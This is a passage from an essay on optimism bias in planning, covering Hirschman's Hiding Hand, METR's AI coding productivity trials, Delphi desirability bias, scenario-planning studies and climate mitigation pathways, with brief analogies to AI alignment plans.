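Selection can produce an overly optimistic plan even if every researcher is honest and sensible, because managers adopt the proposal with the earliest date or investors fund the company with the most hopeful plan. Readers would want to know how many other proposals there were and what dates they gave, but companies seldom publish this.

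A published date may also be a target rather than a forecast, as OpenAI's 2023 goal of solving superintelligence alignment in four years arguably was. A reader can rarely tell which from the text alone, but it helps if the plan includes a probability or describes what the company will do if it misses the date. Companies also don't always have an incentive to sound hopeful, since a safety team that wants a larger budget has some reason to make the problem sound harder.

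### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating difficulty could be good. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), he described a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, built to pulp the local bamboo. Soon after it opened, 85% of the bamboo flowered and died. The managers found other materials, and Hirschman judged that the mill ended up with a more varied supply. The planners would probably never have built the mill if they had foreseen the trouble. His general principle, the "Hiding Hand", was that people start projects because they underestimate the difficulties, then get through them because they are more ingenious than they expected.

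The argument requires planners to underestimate both a project's difficulty and their own ability to overcome it. Suppose they expect a project to cost 100 and bring benefits of 120, but it actually costs 150 and clever improvisation raises the benefits to 200. A planner who knew the true cost but not the true benefit would have cancelled the project, while one who knew both would have gone ahead. Optimism about difficulty therefore helps here only by offsetting pessimism about ability, so it doesn't help planners who are too optimistic about both.

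Flyvbjerg tested the principle in 2016 on 2,062 infrastructure projects. Hirschman's principle predicts that benefits will usually exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. Benefits fell short on average, and only a fifth of projects fit that pattern. One was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but had 90% more use than forecast. Hirschman had studied only 11 projects and admitted privately that he wanted to emphasise unexpected successes. Even Lavagnon Ika, who defends the principle against Flyvbjerg, agrees that the paper mill was a disastrous failure.

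The test is limited because Flyvbjerg had both costs and benefits for only 327 of the projects, and he measured benefits by use in the first year. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, acknowledge the objection that ingenuity might take more than a year to produce benefits. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, called the test a straw man and surveyed the supervisors of 161 World Bank projects. He found Hirschman's pattern about four times as often as its opposite. Flyvbjerg replied that the supervisors were recalling their own projects, and that Ika had counted four of the seven points on his scale as success.

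*A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) avoided both problems by estimating costs and benefits over the whole life of 43 dams. Fourteen dams ran well over budget but still produced more benefit than they cost, while nine ran over and lost money. The difference between fourteen and nine could easily be chance. The fourteen are also weak evidence of ingenuity, because a dam with a large enough expected profit can absorb an overrun without any new ideas. The researchers valued the electricity at what it would have cost to generate from fossil fuel, so a rise in fuel prices could also make a dam look better than planned.

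The dams show that a project can be worth starting even if its forecast was badly wrong. Fourteen of them gained about $11.3 billion in total, while nine lost $2.3 billion. By contrast, Kahneman later thought his textbook team should have given up the day Fox spoke. By the time they finished, the ministry had lost interest, and it never used the book.

In alignment, the case for useful optimism is strongest for starting research. Someone who takes up a hard problem because it looks easy may solve it, or may waste a few years. The case is much weaker for releasing a powerful system. Hirschman's managers had time to look for more bamboo, but a company whose oversight method fails may not get a second attempt.

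### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial that compared experts' expectations of AI with results (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether AI was allowed for each task.

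The programmers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%. Instead, AI increased it by 19%, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They did each task only once, either with AI or without, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

Their attachment to their tools can't be the whole explanation, because outside experts made a larger error. Economists predicted a 39% time saving and machine-learning specialists 38%, even though the researchers had described the study to them in detail. The experts may have relied on AI's strong results on standard tests and on easier, self-contained tasks. They could have misjudged that evidence without any wishful thinking.

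The slowdown applies to the tools used from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In a second trial, which began that August, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original programmers and 4% less for 47 new ones, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included a small slowdown. These figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason.

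Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) found in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* that Microsoft engineers who adopted AI agents early in 2026 completed about 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have. This study measured output, while the trials measured time, and more code changes do not necessarily mean more value. Even so, the original programmers' forecast, which was wrong about the tools they had, may have been about right, or too low, for the tools available a year later.

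People still seem to think AI helps them more than measurements show. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that studies of perceived productivity give more positive results than studies that measure it objectively. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Anyone whose alignment plan relies on AI to speed up the research should therefore measure the speed-up rather than rely on the researchers' impressions of it.

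### Looking for projects like alignment

Kahneman's team could have used Fox's figures because other teams had written curricula. In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky tells people to accept an estimate based on past projects, however long it sounds, but only if their own project is broadly similar. It is unclear which past projects alignment resembles, and the choice greatly affects the estimate. Nearly all the psychology students eventually finished, 40% of the curriculum teams never did, and about one large project in 200 delivered everything it promised on time and on budget.

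Kahneman and Tversky foresaw part of this problem and suggested that very different projects may be easier to compare by percentage overrun than by total cost. A company building software to monitor its AI systems could reasonably use the overruns of other software projects to estimate its own. But a project has a final overrun only if somebody finishes it, and the main uncertainty about a reliable test for deception is whether anyone will find one. Kahneman and Tversky gave a cure for leukaemia as an example of something that must be forecast with little or no relevant record.

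It may be best to break the plan into parts and judge each by the record of similar work, where one exists. For the research part, the closest record is probably that of earlier work on making AI systems behave as intended. In 2013 researchers reported that changes to an image too small for a person to see could make an image classifier mislabel it. A decade later, after thousands of papers, nobody had a general solution. But training language models with human feedback made them much better at following instructions within a few years. A pessimist and an optimist would each remember a different one of these cases, and two cases are too few to give a probability.

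Neither case involved a system that understood its overseers well enough to deceive them. Aviation has a longer safety record, but engineers achieved it by studying crashes, and researchers hope to align very powerful systems without relying on that method.

### When AI arrives earlier than expected

Forecasts of AI capabilities, by contrast, have often underestimated progress. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They expected about 13%, and the result was 50%. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge. But progress was slower than they expected on the test most closely related to safety, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

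Large surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues show a similar shift. In 2022 the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047. Forecasters have also expected too much at times. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and most forecasts for self-driving cars were too early. The evidence that people expect too little is mainly recent and mainly about test scores, whereas the experts in METR's first trial expected too much of AI in practice.

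One reason AI capabilities might beat forecasts while individual projects run late is that many teams are working on the same capabilities at once. The date when an AI system first passes a test depends on the fastest team, so the others can fail without delaying it. An alignment plan, however, usually depends on one or a few teams finishing particular steps.

If both tendencies continue, alignment methods will arrive later than planned and the systems that need them will arrive sooner. Suppose a company expects to have a reliable oversight method in four years and a system that needs it in six. If the method overruns by the same proportion as the students' theses did, it will take about six and a half years. If the system also arrives two years early, the company will have it for about two and a half years before the method is ready. More capable AI could shorten that gap by speeding up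 alignment research, provided that researchers can tell whether the AI's work is right.

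## Studies of expert panels and scenario exercises

Project records show how far off planners were, but not how much each of them wanted the project to succeed. Futures researchers sometimes collect that information. In a Delphi study, experts anonymously answer the same questions over several rounds. After each round, they see how the group answered and can revise their own answers. In many Delphi studies, panellists rate each future development for both probability and desirability, so researchers can check whether the two ratings are correlated.

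### Rating the same future twice

*Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six Delphi studies. Panellists gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted than to developments they felt neutral about, and lower probabilities to those they didn't want. The gap shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear. The panellists had no personal control over these developments, so confidence in their own efforts can't explain the gap.

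For *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, researchers developed 35 scenarios about remote work from earlier rounds of questions and workshops. In 2021 they asked 108 people who worked at least partly from home how desirable each scenario was, how common it was already, and how common it would be in 2030. Desirability had a correlation of 0.43 with the 2030 estimates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The table gives average answers for five of the scenarios.

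| Scenario | Desirability (−3 to 3) | In 2021 | In 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff agree their own hours and place of work with the employer | 2.1 | 39% | 71% |
| Remote work spares people the commute | 2.2 | 50% | 72% |
| Remote work overloads people and strains their private lives | −2.7 | 57% | 50% |
| Staff feel they must always be available | −2.4 | 54% | 57% |
| Staff change employers more often | −1.6 | 27% | 58% |

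The first four rows look like wishful thinking, since people expected the pleasant arrangements to spread and the unpleasant ones to stay about as common as they were. But the last row doesn't fit, and part of the pattern has another possible explanation. Desirability also correlated at 0.33 with how common people thought the scenarios already were. Someone who liked the arrangements they already had, and expected them to last, would rate the same scenarios as desirable and likely without any wishful thinking about the future.

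Experts can also want an outcome they consider improbable. The panel in *Drugs foresight 2020* very much wanted new legislation to reduce the number of designer drugs, but didn't expect it to. The panel also thought new synthetic drugs would probably become much more common, though it didn't want them to. Its preferences didn't determine its forecasts, but they may still have biased them. If the evidence supported a 10% chance that the legislation would work and the panel said 25%, the panel would be too hopeful even though it still considered success improbable.

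### Why the ratings might go together

As with Roosevelt's and Hoover's supporters, wishful thinking is only one possible explanation. Suppose the panellists who most want hydrogen-powered lorries also rate them most likely to succeed. One may be a haulier who was already sure hydrogen was coming, bought some of the lorries and now hopes they catch on. Another may be an engineer whose good test results are a reason to think the lorries both more useful and more likely to succeed.

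The association might be accurate, because governments and companies spend money on things that people want, so popular developments may happen more often than unpopular ones. Some of the association could also come from collecting both ratings in the same questionnaire, if people adjust one answer to fit the other, as the baseball fans in Russo and Corbin's experiment apparently did.

Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations from a correlation, even if they add more panels. They would need random assignment, as in the toy-car experiments, but they can't randomly assign whether transport experts want hydrogen lorries.

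This matters for the correction that Ecken and colleagues proposed, which adjusts each panellist's probability according to how desirable they find the development. As a simplified example, suppose each extra point on a five-point desirability scale goes with 6 more percentage points of probability. If a panellist rates hydrogen lorries two points above neutral and gives them a 60% chance, the correction lowers that to 48%. This removes the bias if the extra 12 points were wishful thinking, but if they came from the engineer's test results, it discards the best information on the panel. Ecken and colleagues sensibly present the adjusted figures alongside the original ones, to show where the results may be biased.

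Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, describe applying the correction to a survey of 110 experts on how COVID-19 would affect European football. They found it laborious and recommend simpler techniques, such as calculating a correlation or statistically removing the influence of desirability, but these don't show which rating influences the other either. They also tried to prevent the bias by showing the experts two arguments for and two against every statement and asking them to comment on both sides.

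Ecken and colleagues were most concerned about panels whose members share a strong wish. If half a panel sells fuel cells and the other half sells diesel, their biases may roughly cancel out in the average. But a panel on whether AI alignment will succeed would contain almost nobody who hoped for failure. Repeated rounds might not help such a panel much, because the average its members see would already contain their shared bias. The correction would also be hard to estimate, because it depends on differences in how desirable panelists find the outcome, and on this question they would hardly differ. The researchers would have to take the size of the adjustment from other questions and assume it applied to this one.

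It would be more informative to wait and compare the panels' forecasts with what happens. Many Delphi statements have a date attached, so researchers could check whether panels overestimated the likelihood of developments they wanted more than the likelihood of developments they felt neutral about. That would show whether hopeful estimates were too high, though not why.

### What evaluations of scenario planning measure

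In scenario planning, an organisation usually writes several exploratory scenarios and checks how its plans would fare in each. The oil company Shell took up the method in the late 1960s, and by 1981 more than a third of the thousand largest American companies reported using it. Its supporters say it makes people less overconfident, because they have to take several futures seriously.

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), written by researchers at RAND, reviewed 52 works that tried to evaluate scenarios and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people often make about their benefits. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, judged the research highly relevant to practice but weak in theory and method. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist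 synthesis*, observed that most of the literature asserts that the method is effective but rarely offers robust evidence for its recommended features.

Only one of the 52 works measured organisations' performance in concrete terms. In 2001 Phelps and colleagues reported that British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. The reason may only be that successful companies have more time to spend on scenarios.

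Other evaluations relied on participants' own reports. After one scenario project, people rated their skills in strategic conversation more highly. At workshops for a Californian water agency, managers came to understand the challenges of climate change better and changed their views on how to respond. An agency could reasonably pay for either result, but participants can enjoy an exercise and learn from it without forecasting any better. Their own impressions of the benefit are also unreliable, as the programmers in METR's first trial showed.

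Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, compared scenario planning with traditional strategy tools in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure. The students who used scenarios also rated the quality of their decisions higher, but the framing result is more convincing because it doesn't rely on students judging their own decisions. It suggests that scenarios can make people less sensitive to how a plan is described. That is useful to anyone reading a success-oriented plan, though the experiment doesn't show that they would judge the plan's chances correctly.

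### Confidence before and after

Experiments on whether scenarios make people less confident have produced three different results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast quantities such as a company's market share, and to give a range around each forecast. Their ranges widened after they used scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure. However, he had no comparison group, so some students might have widened their ranges only because they were thinking about the question a second time.

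Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, included a comparison group that read no scenarios. They had 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two or none, then forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and two conflicting scenarios left people as confident as one did. The number and type of scenarios also affected how uncertain people thought the quantity itself was, which Kuhn and Sniezek treated as separate from confidence. This distinction may partly explain the disagreement with Schoemaker, because someone can give a wide range and feel very sure that the range is right.

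In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied people much more like the usual users of the method. American transport agencies had invited shipping executives, government planners and other specialists to workshops on which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, while keeping the mix of employers similar across groups. The experts spent the morning working on their own scenario and judging the investments in it, then heard in the afternoon how the investments had fared in all the others. Before the workshop, after the morning session and at the end of the day, they said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were.

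Experts' average confidence was 81.1% before a workshop for an ocean port and 81.4% after it, although they changed about 70% of their 285 judgments. The workshop seems to have raised confidence in some judgments and lowered it in others. There was no comparison group that skipped the workshop, so it isn't clear how many judgments would have changed anyway.

The morning session is more relevant to success-oriented planning, because at that point the experts had worked through only one future. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had judged useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour. When the group had judged an investment wasteful, 69% of the changes were against it. The morning's work had not made the assigned scenario any likelier, but it changed what the experts recommended for the real future, much as imagining a Carter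 victory had changed what Carroll's participants expected of the 1976 election.

Other explanations are possible. The discussion may have raised good arguments for an investment that apply in any future, or some experts may have answered as if the question were about the scenario. The experts' own votes also helped decide which investments counted as useful, so some of the agreement results from the study's design. Experts who had been completely sure beforehand changed only about a third of their answers, which suggests that a single scenario most affects people who haven't made up their minds.

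Phadnis and colleagues also found a benefit of scenarios that doesn't depend on accurate probabilities. In a workshop at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between funding specific projects immediately and several more flexible options. The share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65% to 50% after they saw multiple scenarios. An agency that keeps its options open depends less on accurate forecasts, as would an AI company that funded two approaches to oversight because it didn't know which would work.

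### Forecasts with a known answer

None of these studies of experts shows whether the forecasts became more accurate, because nobody yet knows which ports America will need in 2040. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*, avoided this problem by inventing the sales figures. They showed 68 business students 20 weeks of sales for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week. The figures varied at random around 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast. Some students, chosen at random, saw only the figures, while others also got a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product.

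Students without scenarios made sales forecasts that were off by 17 units on average, compared with 24 for students given mildly worded scenarios and 23 for those given strongly worded ones. Commercial forecasting software, using only the figures, was off by 11. Nearly all the students also underestimated how much sales varied, and the scenarios didn't reduce this error.

Goodwin and colleagues think that the students believed whichever scenario matched the latest week's sales. If sales had just risen, the best case seemed to explain why, and the worst case was easy to dismiss. The scenarios did not make the forecasts more optimistic overall, because the students were too pessimistic about products whose sales had just fallen. So a pair of scenarios can make forecasts worse without biasing them towards success. For AI, this would mean that a success scenario seems more convincing than it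 should after a month of encouraging research results, as does a disaster scenario after a bad month.

However, the sales figures in the experiment were random, so the scenarios contained no information about them and could only mislead. A real scenario might give a forecaster useful information, such as news of a competitor's new product.

*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people made forecasts based on a scenario. Also seeing a scenario that described the opposite future made their forecasts more extreme in the direction of the original one, and made them more confident. Adding a chapter on disaster to a hopeful AI plan for balance might therefore lead readers to expect even more from the hopeful path if it happens. However, people were forecasting what would follow from a given scenario, so the results don't show that they thought the scenario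 itself had become more likely.

The best evidence that scenario methods can improve accuracy is still the Good Judgment Project's training experiment, which randomly assigned forecasters and scored them on real events. Probability training helped slightly more than scenario training. The results probably differ from those of the sales experiment partly because the Good Judgment forecasters learned to generate alternatives themselves for questions they could research, while the students in the sales experiment got two finished stories and had nothing to check them against. The scenario training did not involve starting from a desired outcome, so it is evidence for exploratory thinking and not for backcasting.

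### Wanted futures

All these experiments used exploratory scenarios, or pairs of good and bad ones. None compared them with normative scenarios to see which had more effect on the probabilities people gave. There is some evidence that people find it hard to separate probable futures from desirable ones. In a course described in *Transforming Scientists’ Understanding of Science–Society Relations*, groups had to propose probable futures for science over the next 30 years, then desirable ones. They struggled with the second task and tended to keep discussing what was probable. A few saw no point in the exercise, because nobody knows what will happen.

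This is almost the reverse of wishful thinking, since the groups seem to have let their expectations limit what they could wish for. It supports the backcasters' complaint that people who start from present trends have trouble imagining anything else. But the groups were doing a teaching exercise, and nobody recorded any probabilities.

Exploratory scenarios often stay close to present trends too. The European Environment Agency describes a review of 20 scenario studies of American national security. The review was made for a commission that warned in 1999 of a terrorist attack on the scale of 9/11, and it found that all 20 studies tended to extrapolate the concerns of the day. A separate comparison covered 22 scenario studies, and none of those based on computer models included a surprise. Planners who test a hoped-for future against a set of exploratory scenarios, as Kok's panel on European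 fresh water did, may therefore find that it holds up in all of them only because none departs very far from the present.

A few researchers have followed up backcasting projects years later. In 2011 Jaco Quist, Wil Thissen and Philip Vergragt reported on three Dutch projects, about a decade after the earliest of them. They looked for research programmes, partnerships and other activity that had grown out of each vision, and found that a backcast can lead to much follow-up but doesn't do so automatically. This is relevant to whether publishing a vision can help bring it about, but without similar projects that had no backcast, it is hard to say how much of the activity would have happened anyway.

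These studies measured what participants did afterwards, not how probable they had thought the vision was. A project could have inspired ten years of useful research whether the people involved were far too sure of the result or knew all along that it was unlikely. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to ask participants for a probability before and after the backcast, and ask the same of a similar group that spent the time on exploratory scenarios.

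## Climate and energy target scenarios checked against events

For decades, climate researchers have published scenarios of desired futures with specific dates and quantities, and some of those dates have passed. Comparing the scenarios with events shows whether the steps they relied on happened, though not what probability anyone privately gave them.

The best-known target scenarios are the mitigation pathways that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gathers for its reports. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. A mitigation pathway describes how energy use, farming and emissions would have to change to meet such a goal.

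### How modellers build a pathway

Modellers choose the temperature limit first and convert it into a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit. They also make assumptions about population, economic growth and the cost of each technology. They then use an integrated assessment model, which represents the economy, the energy system and land use in equations, to search for the cheapest way to stay within the budget. In many of these models, the task is roughly this:

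Minimise the sum of cost(t) / (1 + r)^t over all years t, keeping total emissions within the budget

Here r is the discount rate, which makes a cost count for less the further away it is. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $50 today, and removing a tonne from the air will cost $200 in fifty years. At a discount rate of 5%, the future $200 counts as about $17, so the cheapest pathway is to emit the tonne now and remove it later. At 2%, it counts as about $74, so the cheapest pathway is to cut emissions now. Removal machines can appear in the result because a modeller listed them as an option at that price, even if nobody believes they will exist.

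Modelers usually assume that the policies in a pathway will be adopted. A solution therefore shows that the target can be met inside the model, but not that parliaments would vote for those policies. When a model finds no solution, there is usually no pathway to publish. Massimo Tavoni and Richard Tol pointed out in 2010 that collections of pathways therefore leave out the failed attempts.

Some pathways do come with a probability, but it is easy to misread. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven new emissions scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. One, called "Low", is designed to have a better than 66% chance of keeping warming below 2°C. That percentage reflects uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions. It is conditional on the world following the scenario,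 so it is P(S | C), like the 80% in the kitchen example.

The chance of success within a scenario can differ greatly from the overall chance of success. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), the most ambitious of the seven scenarios has about a 30% chance of exceeding 2°C, and so about a 70% chance of staying below it. If the world had a 10% chance of following that scenario, the scenario would contribute only 7 percentage points to the overall chance of staying below 2°C.

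Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios, require only that each has a non-negligible chance of occurring, and write that "plausibility is a subjective judgment". They expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. The 1.5°C pathways don't seem to have persuaded climate scientists that success is likely. When the *Guardian* surveyed 380 senior IPCC scientists in 2024, only 6% expected the world to meet the 1.5°C goal, and almost 80% expected at least 2.5°C of warming. The evidence against meeting the goal was already clear by then, so the survey can't rule out that the pathways made people too hopeful ten years earlier, or that they misled politicians more than scientists.

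### Scenarios that events overtook

In the lowest of the previous generation of scenarios, global emissions began to fall rapidly in 2020, which did not happen. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose by another 0.7% during 2025. The new generation's lowest scenario allows 310 billion tonnes of net emissions between 2024 and 2100, compared with about 110 billion in its predecessor. In the new scenario, warming peaks at around 1.8°C in the middle of the century and then falls back towards 1.5°C. Even a path similar to this one requires cuts of 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, according to the latest United Nations figures, given in PIK's *New Emissions Gap Report lays out emission cuts needed* (2026).

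A pathway to 1.5°C now means one on which warming exceeds 1.5°C for decades and then comes back down, whereas ten years ago it could still mean one on which warming never went much above that level. Modellers are open about this change. The goal has become easier, and the world is nevertheless further from meeting it, but someone who hears every few years that a pathway to 1.5°C still exists could easily conclude that the chances have held steady.

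The highest-emission scenarios have been no more accurate. The previous generation's highest scenario led to about 4.7°C of warming by 2100, while the new generation's leads to 3.3°C. Van Vuuren and colleagues now call the old emission levels implausible because renewables have become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have been lower. However, Hausfather explains that only about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between the old worst case and the warming expected under today's policies reflects real progress, and that the rest exists because the old scenario was never particularly likely.

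Many researchers and journalists had presented the scenario as "business as usual", although its designers meant it as a worst case. Hardly anyone wanted that future, so wishful thinking can't explain the mistake. A detailed, official description with numbers for every decade may be enough to make people treat a scenario as a forecast, whether or not they want it to happen.

### The dispute over carbon removal

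Most pathways for limiting warming to 2°C rely on taking carbon dioxide out of the air. The IPCC's 2014 report included 116 scenarios with at least a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C, and Pete Smith and colleagues found that 101 of them used removal technologies in the second half of the century. The main method was to grow plants, burn them for energy, and capture and bury the carbon dioxide, which nobody had done at anything near the required scale.

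Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, objected that negative-emission technologies gave governments a reason to delay. In a passage that Magill (2016) quotes, they called the technologies "not an insurance policy, but rather an unjust and high-stakes gamble". They supported research on carbon removal and even its eventual use, but they advised planning emission cuts as if it would never work on a large scale, and aiming for a lower temperature if it did.

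Klaus Lackner, a pioneer of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, replied with several colleagues in a letter to *Science*. They saw no evidence that faith in carbon removal had delayed anything. They argued that countries were failing to cut emissions because each hoped others would do the work, and that giving up on removal wouldn't change that. Removal might suffer less from this problem, they said, because it needs money rather than changes in behaviour. They also cited the integrated assessment modellers' finding that the Paris goals would require many different technologies. They compared removal to throwing a drowning person a life preserver, which may not save them but isn't a gamble. Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016) reprints the letter with Anderson and Peters's answer.

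Anderson and Peters answered that relying on carbon removal is more like letting someone jump into a torrent because a way to rescue them may be invented later. Scenarios without removal allow much less fossil fuel use, so using them would make the gap between what governments have promised and what they need to do look much larger.

Both sides seem partly right. In the models, assuming removal later does mean smaller cuts now, as the $17 tonne shows. But Anderson and Peters cited mostly evidence about scenarios, which can't show that any government cut emissions less because of those scenarios. Lackner's group gave a good reason to develop removal but did not show that it would work. The Paris goals look implausible without removal, but that isn't evidence about how likely removal is.

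The two analogies differ over whether the person is already in the water. If emissions would be the same either way, trying carbon removal can only help. If people emit more because they expect removal to work and it fails, they end up worse off than if they had never counted on it. A company that releases an AI system because it trusts a faulty test for deception runs the same risk.

### How much carbon capture has been built

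The main methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air require plants that capture it and store it underground, and many pathways also use these plants to cut emissions from power stations and factories. Researchers can use the industry's record of announced projects for a kind of reference class forecasting. *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* (Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell, 2024) found that 88% of the capacity planned between 1972 and 2018 was never built. If companies had completed the wave of projects they announced around 2010, the world would have had about 270 million tonnes of annual capacity instead of 40 million.

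The table compares what the researchers considered achievable by 2030 with what the scenarios assume. For scale, the world emits roughly 40,000 million tonnes a year.

| Carbon capture capacity | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Operating in 2022 | 40 |
| 2030, if plans fail as often as in the past (88%) | 70 |
| 2030, if plans double and only 45% fail | 370 |
| 2030, median 2°C pathway | 300 |
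| 2030, median 1.5°C pathway | 900 |
| 2030, net-zero scenario of the International Energy Agency (2023) | 1,000 |

Kazlou and colleagues use the 45% failure rate of early American nuclear power plans as an optimistic comparison. The historical failure rate, adjusted for today's mix of projects, is 76%. The forecast varies fivefold depending on the reference class and the number of new plans, but even the most favourable combination falls well short of the typical 1.5°C pathway. Projects take about five years to complete, so even a large number of projects announced now would come too late for 2030.

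The researchers then asked whether each pathway's later growth in carbon capture was in line with the fastest growth of nuclear, wind or solar power at a similar stage. Only 14% of the 2°C pathways and 4% of the 1.5°C pathways passed every test. These percentages aren't the chances of meeting the targets, because other routes exist. The one pathway that passed in the strictest 1.5°C group used no carbon capture and relied on people using much less energy. But the figures do suggest that modellers had assumed growth in carbon capture that the technology's record didn't support.

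Ten years after Anderson and Peters's criticism, the scenarios still depend on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that the new low scenarios account for how quickly removal can grow. Hausfather calculates that the scenario relying least on removal would still take out 655 billion tonnes by 2150, and the one relying most on it would take out 2,360 billion, equal to about sixty years of today's emissions. By 2100, the latter would capture around 16 billion tonnes a year directly from the air, some 400 times the combined capacity of all carbon capture plants operating in 2022. It would also store about 1,750 billion tonnes underground, more than the "prudent" limit of 1,460 billion that Gidden and colleagues proposed in 2025, though the uncertainty around that limit extends to 2,710 billion.

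### Judging plausibility apart from desirability

Since 2021, researchers at the University of Hamburg have asked whether society is actually moving towards climate goals, a question most pathways leave open. In *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook 2024*, Engels, Marotzke and colleagues (2024) state that their judgments of how plausible a future is do not depend on how desirable it is, because they want to avoid both overly hopeful and fatalistic expectations.

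Their method starts with a target, such as net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, and a theory of how societies change. The theory identifies ten social drivers, including regulation, lawsuits, protest, company behaviour and consumption. For each driver, the researchers collect evidence on how strongly it is pushing the world towards or away from the target. They then judge the target as a whole.

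In the 2024 edition, the latest to cover the whole world, six drivers supported some reduction in emissions, but none supported reaching net zero by 2050. The media sometimes helped and sometimes hindered. Company behaviour, consumption and trends in fossil fuel divestment worked against the target, though divestment had been helping only a year earlier. The researchers concluded that neither net zero by 2050 nor limiting warming to 1.5°C is plausible, even if warming temporarily overshoots 1.5°C. According to the research group's own summary, CLICCS's *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook*, the 2023 edition found that staying well below 2°C could become plausible if governments raise their ambitions and keep their promises.

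A newer study from the same group, Janssen (2025) in *Climate Action*, applies the approach to Germany, whose government has promised climate neutrality by 2045. It reports that five of the seven social processes it examined at least partly support the goal, but too weakly, so reaching it is currently "hardly realistic". In one of its examples, a law meant to prepare households for rising fuel prices backfired. The law caused such a fierce public argument in 2023 that people rushed to buy oil and gas heating, while sales of heat pumps collapsed.

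Van Vuuren and colleagues include a scenario that overshoots 1.5°C and returns to it, with net-zero emissions around mid-century, and they consider it plausible. The Hamburg group considers much the same future implausible. They may disagree mostly about what "plausible" means. The scenario designers require a "non-negligible" likelihood, which is close to saying that the scenario could happen. According to DKRZ's *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook* (2021), the Hamburg group's first edition required an "appreciable probability", which is closer to calling the scenario probable. If the designers' threshold were 1% and Hamburg's were 10%, both could put the chance at 4% and still reach opposite verdicts. Neither group gives a number, because both think the uncertainty is too deep, so readers can't tell whether they disagree about how likely that future is.

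Judging an outcome's plausibility separately from its desirability is better than offering a pathway with no judgment of plausibility. But nobody can yet say how accurate the Hamburg method is, because its main judgments are about 2050. A driver whose effect reverses within a year also isn't a very firm basis for judging the next twenty-five years. And because the method starts from present social conditions, it may underestimate the chance of changes that those conditions don't yet support.

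### Solar and wind power

In the 2000s, Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy and against nuclear power, began publishing scenarios called Energy [R]evolution. It designed them to reach a future it openly wanted. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and whose outlooks many investors rely on, published much lower projections for solar and wind power.

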